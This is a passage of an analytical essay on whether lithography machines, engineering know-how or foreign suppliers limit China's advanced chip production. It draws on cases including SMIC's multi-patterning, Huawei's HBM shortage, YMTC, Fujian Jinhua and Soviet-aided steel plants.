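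The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's newest process, are 32.5 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured them in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* by cutting open a Huawei phone processor and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. One DUV exposure can't print wires this close together, so SMIC has to multiply the lines it can print. The simplest way is to split the pattern between two masks, expose and etch the first half, then expose and etch the second half in the gaps. The second exposure has to land exactly midway between the first lines. If it is 1.5 nm off, one gap shrinks by 1.5 nm and the next grows by the same amount.

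For its finest layers SMIC seems to use a method that avoids this problem by growing the extra lines:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 130 nm apart, which DUV can do easily.
2. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film that covers the tops and sides of the lines.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides, so each line now has a thin wall along both edges.
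4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. The walls remain, 65 nm apart.
5. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new temporary lines, which gives walls 32.5 nm apart.
6. These walls serve as the stencil for the wires. Further exposures then cut the wires wherever the circuit needs them to end.

An EUV machine could print the same lines in one exposure. The DUV route needs several films and etches, with cleaning and measuring in between, plus the cuts. Any unevenness in the films carries over to the wires, whose widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in Ahmad and Wagner's images.

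Alignment also matters for the cuts and for the layers above. Those widths leave gaps of about 10 nm, so a cut that lands 1.5 nm off uses up 15% of a gap. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the most accurate machines that ASML may sell to China align to within 1.5 nm, while its newest machines achieve less than 1 nm.

The added steps reduce yield even when each goes well. If multi-patterning adds 60 steps and each leaves 99.5% of the chips working, 74% survive all 60. At 99.9% per step, 94% do. If those rates are for a 1 cm² phone chip, the random-defect model predicts that 9% of 8 cm² AI processors would survive the same steps at the lower rate and 62% at the higher. A fab without EUV has more steps to get right, so losing the machines makes skill more important.

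The steps also take up machine time. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process uses more than 60 lithography layers. At 60 layers per wafer, a machine that prints 165 layers an hour, half of ASML's advertised speed, could finish about 2,000 wafers a month if it never stopped, so 15 machines could finish about 30,000. At 80 layers per wafer, they could finish about 22,000. Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected a 5 nm process without EUV to cost only about 20% more per wafer than one with it, before counting any extra defective chips.

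Intel's history suggests that skill does not make it easy to produce advanced chips without EUV lithography. Intel had as much experience as any chipmaker, but its 10 nm process, which it designed around aggressive multi-patterning instead of EUV, reached volume production about three years late.

### SMIC's processes and how much it can make

SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips made with its N+1 process by 2022. Huawei returned to the phone market in 2023 with a chip made on the next process, N+2, and the phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner cut open uses N+3. N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's N3P (224 million). That is slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV, though some analysts call N+3 a 5 nm process. In 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected N+3 to exceed 130 million. Ahmad and Wagner now estimate that the next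 process, N+4, could reach 138 million, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, but would need quadruple patterning on more layers and leave less room for error.

Nobody outside SMIC seems to know its yields. Patel, Ahmad and Xie, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported remarks by Chinese contacts that SMIC's N+2 process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre in 2023, twice TSMC's level. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the same firm, called SMIC's yields poor, particularly on large chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes in one illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An 8 cm² processor would have a yield of 33% at a density of 0.14 and 12% at 0.26.

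Estimates of capacity differ even more:

- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues gave SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative.
- Nikkei's unnamed sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), put the current output of all Chinese fabs at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years.
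- Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 wafers of AI chips a month by 2027, according to Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank had cut its forecast because of low yields.

These figures measure different things. SemiAnalysis counted what the fabs could process, Nikkei's sources described what they turn out, and Morgan Stanley counted only wafers for AI chips. A new fab may have its machines in place long before it uses them fully. But a company with so many customers seems unlikely to leave more than half of its scarcest capacity idle, so at least one of the first two figures is probably wrong.

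SMIC's yields at 7 nm are a problem for the case that machinery is the constraint. TSMC brought its first 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month, with very high yields, using ASML's NXT:1980i, and SMIC can buy that model's successors. The two companies had similar machines for most of that process, so if SMIC's yields at 7 nm are still worse, much of the gap must come from skill or from the quality of its supplies and servicing. This comparison doesn't apply at higher densities, because TSMC and Samsung switched to EUV.

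### Whether lithography or memory limits Huawei's AI processors

Most of SMIC's AI chips go to Huawei for its Ascend processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of these processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. It based the 2026 figure on how many processors each source of memory could support, and the total matches the number the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship.

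| Ascend processor | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI estimate) | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper, slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which date from 2022, while the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore under 4%, or at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is a guess based on jumps in the revenue of two distributors, but smuggled memory accounts for a small part of the total.

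HBM looks like the tighter limit for Huawei at present. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make only about 300,000 of its 910C processors in 2026 with the HBM available, but over five million if it had enough HBM for every processor die SMIC could make. They also noticed that China asked the United States in trade talks to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines, though Beijing may only have thought it had a better chance of getting the memory. Their forecast proved too low because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM.

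The estimate of five million depends on the firm's high figure for SMIC's capacity. On the lowest figure, from Nikkei's sources, lithography and HBM would be about equally tight. Huawei's million or so 950-series processors have two 4 cm² dies each. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and with packaging spoiling a fifth of the good dies, they would need about 4,400 wafers a month. The 910C has larger dies, many of which TSMC made before the Americans discovered the orders, but making all of them at SMIC would take another 6,300 wafers. If Huawei also made 40 million phone processors a year, they would take a further 10,700. The total is over 21,000 wafers a month, about a third of SemiAnalysis's capacity for 2026 but slightly more than all the output that Nikkei's sources describe. On that lower figure, other Chinese designers would get no wafers. TrendForce has described SMIC's limited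 advanced capacity as a threat to the growth of Cambricon, one of those designers.

A shortage of HBM can have causes other than a lack of machinery. CXMT, China's main memory maker, will have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 but will use only about 30,000 of that for HBM, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Ordinary memory is currently more profitable, and a wafer produces more than three times as many bits of it as of HBM. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's HBM yield at about 25%, because 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the finished stacks do. They blame both equipment and a lack of know-how for the low yield, but mostly blame inexperience for the losses in stacking, which involves fewer controlled machines. If CXMT doubled its yield, it could make twice as much HBM with the same machines.

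AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* guesses that China will produce about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for 600,000 processors. The units must be stacks for its arithmetic to work. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had expected 2 million stacks. If the higher figure is right, SMIC's wafer supply will limit chip production sooner.

Lithography will probably matter more in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to about 9-fold, for a total gap of about 100-fold. Huawei could attach more processing silicon to each gigabyte, but that would take more of SMIC's wafers. It could also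 use denser transistors, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5–7 nm until at least the end of the decade.

Huawei has adapted to low yields by making its dies smaller. The 910C used two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, and the 950 uses two of about 4 cm². At a defect density of 0.26 defects per cm², that raises the yield per die from 18% to 35%, so each wafer gives about twice as much working silicon. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that yields on N+3 will be too low for large data-centre chips, whereas Epoch AI thinks the 950's dies are made on N+3. Both could be right if Huawei can keep the dies small. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another in its AI processors. This would fit more transistors in a given area without finer printing, but the yield losses of the two layers would compound.

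### China's own lithography machines

China is trying to escape the constraint by building its own machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, 28 July 2026) reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that absorbed teams from two older Chinese lithography firms, has begun producing immersion DUV machines. The Information had reported the day before that production would be about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that ASML makes about 130 a year and finds that Chinese firms are much stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography.

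If the Chinese machines worked as well as ASML's, the arithmetic above suggests that five would support about 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 20 would support 40,000, which are half and twice Nikkei's figure of 20,000. But Potkin's source expected more testing and said the machines were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan said that a fab needs accurate alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, and that a handful of machines doesn't demonstrate this. For the next few years, the home-grown machines will probably matter mostly as insurance against a ban on ASML's DUV machines or their servicing.

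EUV is much further off. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source that produces just over 15 W. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of its components are Chinese and that the company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. In 2017 ASML reached 250 W, the level chipmakers had wanted for volume production, and its newer machines use about 500 W. Since each wafer needs a certain dose of light, a 15 W source would print roughly one-seventeenth as many wafers an hour as a 250 W one. The source is also only one part of a machine that needs mirrors, a vacuum system and stages that move the wafer precisely. A separate Chinese team has built a complete prototype in Shenzhen, but Potkin says it is years from production.

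*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He said China had claimed to have a DUV machine some years earlier, but he had yet to hear of it in mass production. South Korean chipmakers compete with China, but the modest power of the Langdao source supports the experts' scepticism.

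### Building a machine and using one

The main objection to the machinery case is that an EUV machine is a product of know-how. ASML and its suppliers spent decades learning how to make one, and China is short of machines because it has not learnt the same things. On this view, the machinery constraint is a lack of know-how in toolmaking.

That is true of China as a whole over ten or fifteen years. With enough of ASML's knowledge it could build its own machines. But the people who know how to build a machine are not the people who know how to use it. Engineers at ASML and its suppliers know how to fire a laser at tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and collect the light with almost perfectly smooth mirrors. TSMC's engineers know how much light each resist needs, how to keep particles off the masks and how the next etch will respond. Neither company could do the other's work. When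 ASML sells a machine, the buyer benefits from the knowledge that went into it without having to learn it, so a fab engineer who changes employers doesn't bring the knowledge needed to build one.

If SMIC lacks the know-how to use machines, hiring more TSMC veterans should close most of the gap, but if it lacks the machines themselves, the veterans would soon run into the same limits as their new colleagues. The physicists in Collins's studies of lasers and sapphire had to build their own apparatus, so those studies don't separate the know-how to build machines from the know-how to use them. The distinction matters for chips because a fab buys its machines, although it still depends on their makers for parts and service engineers.

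### What SMIC would gain from either alone

Suppose ASML delivered 20 EUV machines to SMIC but no engineers moved there. At first SMIC would gain little, because its processes and its customers' designs assume DUV, and it would have to develop new recipes, masks and design kits. Rapidus has shown that a fab can have EUV running and still struggle to make working memory cells. But SMIC already ships complex processors, which is a big advantage over Rapidus, so it could plausibly have a useful EUV process within two to four years. It could then replace quadruple patterning with single exposures, which would cut steps, cost and defects. TSMC's figures for N3P suggest that SMIC could also approach twice its present density over time. No improvement in skill could get it that far with DUV machines. A captured Taiwanese fab would give SMIC's engineers EUV machines that already work, so if machinery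 is the constraint, such a fab looks more valuable than Breckenfeld supposed.

Suppose instead that several hundred TSMC engineers joined SMIC and the machines stayed the same. Yields could rise much sooner, perhaps within a year. If defect density fell from 0.26 to 0.1, the level of a mature process, the yield of a 4 cm² die would rise from 35% to 67%, nearly doubling the number of working dies per wafer. For a 6.65 cm² die, the number would almost triple. These gains are upper bounds, because some of SMIC's defects come from its extra steps and less accurate machines. The newcomers' experience would also help less on N+3 and N+4, because TSMC made its 5 nm process with EUV. SMIC's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop processors, and its own engineers probably know more than anyone about reaching such densities without EUV.

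If HBM is the limit, neither twenty EUV machines nor a group of TSMC engineers would do much for Huawei's AI processors in 2026. CXMT's yield on its stacks would still be 25% with either one, and most of the TSMC engineers have never made memory. A few dozen people from SK Hynix who know how to stack memory dies might add more to China's output of AI processors this year than either.

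## The case that a fab depends on its suppliers

Huawei's shortage of HBM shows that a chipmaker can have machines and engineers and still run short of something it buys from other firms. Some people think every advanced fab depends on its suppliers in the same way. A fab constantly needs spare parts, service visits, software, photoresist, gases and masks, and a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of this. On this view, an occupier of Taiwan would gain little even if it captured the fabs intact and every TSMC engineer agreed to stay.

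Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "not operable", according to NBC Bay Area. He said the factory depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals to spare parts and engineering software. That October, Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that TSMC could not keep producing without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that China might get hold of the golden hen, but "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". According to The Edge Singapore, he added that the United States and other countries could cut off TSMC's output without destroying its plants.

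*Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the argument in more detail. It opposes the proposal that the United States or Taiwan should destroy TSMC's fabs in a war. It argues that Washington could instead bar American companies from supporting the fabs, and that whoever seized them would then be unable to maintain the machines, let alone keep up with competitors.

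All three speakers had a reason to describe the fabs as useless to a conqueror. Liu and Chen wanted to discourage an invasion, and the think tank writer wanted to discourage demolition. Chen mentioned ASML's lithography machines, and the Council on Foreign Relations article quotes the historian Chris Miller on American machines that nobody else can replace, but a captured fab would already contain both. The argument therefore depends on maintenance, and none of the three said how long the machines would run without it. The fabs would be worth almost nothing to an occupier if they stopped within a few weeks, but in three years the occupier could make a great many AI chips and learn to make some of the parts.

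### Why one missing input wastes the others

Economists have a model for production of this kind. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its simplest form, the production function is:

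output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

There are n tasks with one worker on each, B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, and each q, between 0 and 1, measures how well one worker does one task. Because the q's are multiplied together, one q near zero brings output near zero, however high the others are. Kremer also assumed that a firm cannot make up for one careless worker by hiring two. He wanted to explain why skilled people work together and why incomes differ so much between countries, but the same arithmetic applies to a fab.

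Suppose a fab has three inputs: machines, staff and supplies. The machine score is the share of the necessary equipment that is in place and good enough. The staff score is the share of their work that staff do without spoiling wafers. The supply score is the share of the time that parts, chemicals and service arrive when needed. The scores below are invented.

| Situation | Machines | Staff | Supplies | Output, as a share of the maximum |
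|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab in peacetime | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Captured, staff gone, suppliers still delivering | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Captured, staff present, suppliers gone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 27% |
| Captured, staff and suppliers gone | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9% |

Winning back the staff raises output from 27% to 86% if the suppliers are still delivering, but only from 9% to 27% if they are not. Engineers therefore add about three times as much output for an occupier who has spare parts. The term "binding constraint" is ambiguous in this model because a 10% improvement in any one score raises output by 10%. The weakest input matters most only because it has the most room to improve. A score of 0.30 could triple, while a score of 0.95 can hardly rise.

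Real fabs are more forgiving than Kremer's model. SMIC makes up for a missing EUV machine with extra steps, a fab with poor yields can run more wafers, and a locally made part can still be used even if it wears out twice as fast. Gases and photoresist come closer to Kremer's assumption, because a lithography machine can't print anything without usable resist. The model also leaves out time, which matters a great deal for supplies because their score stays near 1 while the storeroom is full and starts to fall when it empties. Chinese fabs whose suppliers have already left are the best places to find out how fast it falls.

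### Fujian Jinhua in 2018

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, set out in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. By October 2018, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), it had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month, and it was within months of its deadline for full-scale production of around 60,000. UMC, a large Taiwanese chipmaker, was developing the manufacturing process with Jinhua under licence. Engineers from ASML and KLA were on the factory floor, advising on their machines.

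The US government put Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to those listed. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) gives 30 October as the effective date. Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement, and KLA and Lam Research recalled theirs. ASML, a Dutch company, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. Many Jinhua employees learnt only afterwards that their foreign colleagues had left.

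Jinhua kept its building, its installed machines and most of its own workers. Naura, a Beijing equipment maker, kept shipping to it, and managers looked for other equipment in Japan and South Korea. But Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that UMC had dissolved the joint development team, and that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent were back in Taiwan. Production was still due to halt by March 2019, about four or five months after the ban, when Jinhua's imported materials would run out.

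Nearly eight years later, Jinhua still doesn't seem to be producing in volume. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* names CXMT as the only Chinese company to have reached that stage. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports an August 2026 forecast by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, that Jinhua would receive equipment by the end of the year for a first phase of 60,000 wafers a month, the capacity it had planned for 2018. Citrini also says Beijing is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua, which suggests that Jinhua lacks a manufacturing process as well as machines.

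Supporters of the know-how position could also claim this case, because the UMC engineers, who knew the process, left at the same time as the suppliers. Jinhua was also still ramping up, with less than a tenth of its planned output, and seems to have had little warning and small stocks. The case shows how fast suppliers can withdraw, and that a Dutch company may leave along with the American ones, but it is weak evidence of how long a mature fab with a full storeroom and an experienced workforce would last without its suppliers.

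### YMTC after October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) of Wuhan was much better prepared. It makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and data centres, and it was already selling chips made with its own process when Washington issued export rules in October 2022. Those rules required a licence to supply equipment for making flash chips of 128 layers or more. They also covered services and restricted what Americans could do for advanced Chinese fabs.

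Within days Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing their staff, or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. YMTC also asked its American employees in core technical posts to leave, according to TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*, which relays a Financial Times story. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reports that the suppliers' engineers could no longer install new machines or replace faulty components in the fab. YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the preceding weeks. Nobody outside the company knew whether YMTC's own engineers could service the American and Dutch machines.

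YMTC's four years of production suggest that somebody could keep its American equipment running. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* puts the capacity of the company's first two fabs at 200,000 wafers a month in the spring of 2026, and says that stockpiled foreign machines keep them running. Counterpoint Research, cited in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026), ranked YMTC third worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, with 14% of flash shipments, ahead of Micron. YMTC was also mass-producing a 267-layer chip, more than twice the layer count at which the American rules begin. A worldwide shortage of flash helped its sales, but it could not have met that demand with idle machines. It is unclear whether YMTC's own engineers, independent contractors, or both now repair the American equipment.

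YMTC turned to Chinese equipment makers for new capacity, and quality suffered at first. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) lists AMEC, Naura and Piotech among its new suppliers, but reports more defects and lower yields in the latest chips made with Chinese machines. By 2026 more than half of the equipment for its third fab was Chinese. The company wants up to 70% for a fourth, Wang reported in November in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (2026). Construction should begin in 2027, though YMTC had not yet placed formal orders, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026).

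These figures count against the Council on Foreign Relations article, which predicted that Chinese owners cut off from American support would be unable to maintain their existing equipment. YMTC has kept most of its output going for four years. The figures also count against the chip analyst Linley Gwennap's remark in DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* that building a leading-edge fab without equipment from the American firms was "pretty much impossible". YMTC's third fab still contains many foreign machines, but Chinese ones now outnumber them.

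This is easier for YMTC, which makes flash memory, than it would be for a maker of AI processors. Flash makers increase capacity by stacking more layers, so they can keep the same lithography from one generation to the next and depend mainly on etching, deposition and bonding, where Chinese equipment is strongest. YMTC still imports its lithography machines, and Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced flash continues to depend on foreign equipment. Flash chips also have spare memory blocks that can replace faulty ones, so the extra defects that YMTC accepted would do much more harm to an 8 cm² processor with few spare parts.

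### How a fab runs without its suppliers

A fab that has lost its suppliers can take parts from some machines to repair others. Suppose it has 20 identical etching machines, each with ten kinds of part that can fail, and no spares. Twenty parts then fail, two of each kind, all in different machines, so every machine stops. Technicians can get 18 machines running again by swapping parts, because 18 good parts of each kind remain. But if all 20 failures are of one kind, such as a ring that wears away in use, swapping won't help and the fab needs a new source of rings. A cut-off fab would therefore do best to stockpile or copy the few parts that wear out fastest. It would also need people who can take a machine apart and get it back within specification, because a skilled crew can make the same stock of parts go a good deal further.

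China has been building up alternative suppliers for years. Chinese machines made up about 35% of the machines installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25% in 2024, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Chinese equipment makers have orders into 2027, but Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, warns that late component deliveries could hold them up. Replacing a foreign supplier can therefore shift the shortage from the machines to their components.

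Materials may be harder to replace than metal parts, because a fab consumes them with every wafer and photoresist generally keeps for only months. HBM, which is essential to AI processors, is another gap. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company was making it in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships.

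YMTC's suppliers withdrew their engineers and machines, but a current case may better show what happens to a fab that loses its materials as well. In April 2026 Washington told Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and others about new restrictions on tools and materials bound for two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). According to *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*, Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali had planned to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year, with help from SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Huawei. If Huali reaches that figure on time, the case that fabs depend on their suppliers will look weaker for logic chips made without EUV.

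### EUV machines and remote disabling

None of this Chinese experience is with EUV machines. In June 2026, ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one, according to Euronext's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool*. It was responding to a report that the US Commerce Secretary feared one had reached the country. If ASML is right, China has no stock of EUV parts, no local firm that has made them for working machines, and few if any engineers who have serviced an EUV machine in a Chinese fab. An occupier of Taiwan would start with whatever EUV spares it found on the island.

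Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a Bloomberg story from May 2024, cites unnamed people who said EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's parts. It is also the main public source on remote disabling. Two of its sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut down TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

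The evidence that ASML could shut down its machines remotely is reasonable but thin. The sources were anonymous, but more than one described the capability, and ASML did not deny it. The story covers only EUV machines, so it is not evidence about whether Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA could do the same to theirs. It also doesn't cover how long a shutdown would last or whether an occupier could reverse it. If the machines would stop quickly without parts anyway, a remote shutdown would mainly deprive the occupier of the first weeks or months of output.

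Bloomberg's sources did not say how long "quickly" meant, and TSMC's own staff could probably lengthen the period. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts that let them do part of the routine maintenance themselves, and TSMC has that access. An occupier with TSMC's engineers would therefore get more wafers from the same stock of spare parts than one without them, but the engineers could not make a new light source or mirror when the old one failed.

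If the EUV machines stopped, TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm processes would stop too. The immersion DUV machines in the same fabs could not take over without new masks and recipes, and probably years of work. But TSMC's first 7 nm process uses immersion machines closely related to those SMIC operates, and etching and deposition equipment from the same firms whose machines YMTC has kept running since 2022.

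## What happened when plants and machines were taken without their people

YMTC kept its American machines running with staff who already knew its process. A captured fab whose engineers had fled or refused to work would have no such staff. Nobody has ever taken over an advanced fab without its engineers, so the closest evidence comes mostly from older industries where governments seized or bought plants, machines or patents but got few of the people who had used them. The new owners usually had years to learn, while an occupier of Taiwan would want chips within months.

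### Steel plants with and without Soviet teachers

The most careful study, *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026), uses annual reports to follow 304 Chinese steel plants from 1949 to 2000. The plants were part of the "156 Projects", a set of heavy industrial clusters that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s at a cost equal to about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. The Soviet Union had promised each plant new machinery, with blueprints, that duplicated one of 14 Soviet plants. It had also promised to send experts to China for about three years to teach engineers, supervisors and skilled technicians to run the machines, plan production and control quality.

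Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China. Soviet experts had to learn to use the newest machines before leaving for China, then wait for translators who were still learning Chinese. China therefore started all the plants on old domestic machinery. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts and stopped shipments. By then, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

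Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were supposed to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The training team reached China in 1958 and had visited only Baotou when Moscow called it home. Gardner Clark, an American who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, saw all three plants in the early 1960s.

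| Plant | What it had received by July 1960 | What Clark saw |
|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Furnace and training | Systematic quality control and high-quality steel |
| Tangshan | Furnace only | Workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking", flawed products and a great deal of scrap |
| Taiyuan | Neither | A new building with machinery like that of a 1930s factory |

Giorcelli and Li compared the groups with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

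log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β(t) × machines + γ(t) × training + error

Here t is the number of years since the plant received its transfer, or should have received it. "Machines" and "training" equal 1 for plants that got them and 0 for the rest. The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them in the same year. β(t) is the lead of plants with Soviet machines over plants without, and γ(t) is the extra lead of plants whose staff were also trained.

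For the first two years the new machines made no significant difference on their own, probably because the staff struggled to operate them. After seven years the machines-only plants were making 12% more steel than the plants that had received nothing. The lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer significant. Plants that also received training were producing 7.9% more than machines-only plants after two years. The gap grew to 19% after 20 years and 49% after 40. Productivity followed much the same path.

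The training worked partly by changing routines. Soviet experts taught staff to sample molten iron systematically, which cut the time to check its chemistry from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. Trained plants did more preventive maintenance and had fewer unexpected stoppages. They also scrapped 7–16% less output than machines-only plants, and customers rejected less of what they shipped.

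The gap kept widening for 40 years, which those habits don't explain. By the late 1960s the Soviet machinery was obsolete, and China, under a Western embargo until 1978, could not easily buy replacements. The trained plants developed a newer steelmaking process at home and replaced their Soviet equipment with continuous casting furnaces. Machines-only plants were no more likely to do either than plants that had received nothing from the Soviet Union. When trade reopened, the machines-only plants bought Western machines to replace their own, while the trained plants mostly bought equipment to add to what they had.

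Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity, staff, planned delivery dates and distance from coal before the transfers, and that their output had moved in parallel for five years. This makes it less likely that officials had sent machines and teachers first to the plants they expected to do best. Beijing could hardly have redirected the aid, since each machine and each expert matched a particular Soviet plant. The results also hold without Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks earlier, and the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution don't seem to have hit one group harder than another. However, the plants may have overstated their output, since they reported it to the state that set their targets, although customers could check the tonnage. They also belonged to only 20 clusters, so the study has fewer than 304 independent cases.

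For chips, the study's biggest gap is that no plant got training without machines, so it can't show what good teachers would have achieved with the old Chinese equipment. That is roughly SMIC's position without EUV. The study does show that know-how and machinery are more valuable together, and that a workforce with little training can still run good machines for a while. The Chinese staff had much less education than SMIC's engineers have. In 1957, fewer than 35% of the engineers and technicians in Chinese factories had gone beyond technical middle school.

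Mistakes also do less damage in steelmaking than in chipmaking, because a flawed batch of steel may still be worth selling. If an inexperienced crew let defect density double from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre, a maker of phone chips would lose about a tenth of its output, similar to the gap in the early years between steel plants with and without training. A maker of 8 cm² AI processors would lose more than half of its output.

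The plants that received only machines lost their lead when their equipment aged, and chip equipment ages faster. Soviet furnaces stayed modern for a decade or more, while leading chipmakers introduce a new process every two or three years. An occupier who could run TSMC's fabs but not improve them would therefore fall behind much sooner than Tangshan did.

### German patents after the First World War

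The Chinese plants had blueprints and machines, whereas American firms after the First World War tried to work mainly from documents. Germany dominated organic chemistry, and its firms held most of the American patents on synthetic dyes and drugs. A week before the armistice in November 1918, Congress allowed the government to confiscate all enemy-owned US patents, more than 4,500 of which covered chemicals. The Chemical Foundation, set up for the purpose, licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms between 1919 and 1926.

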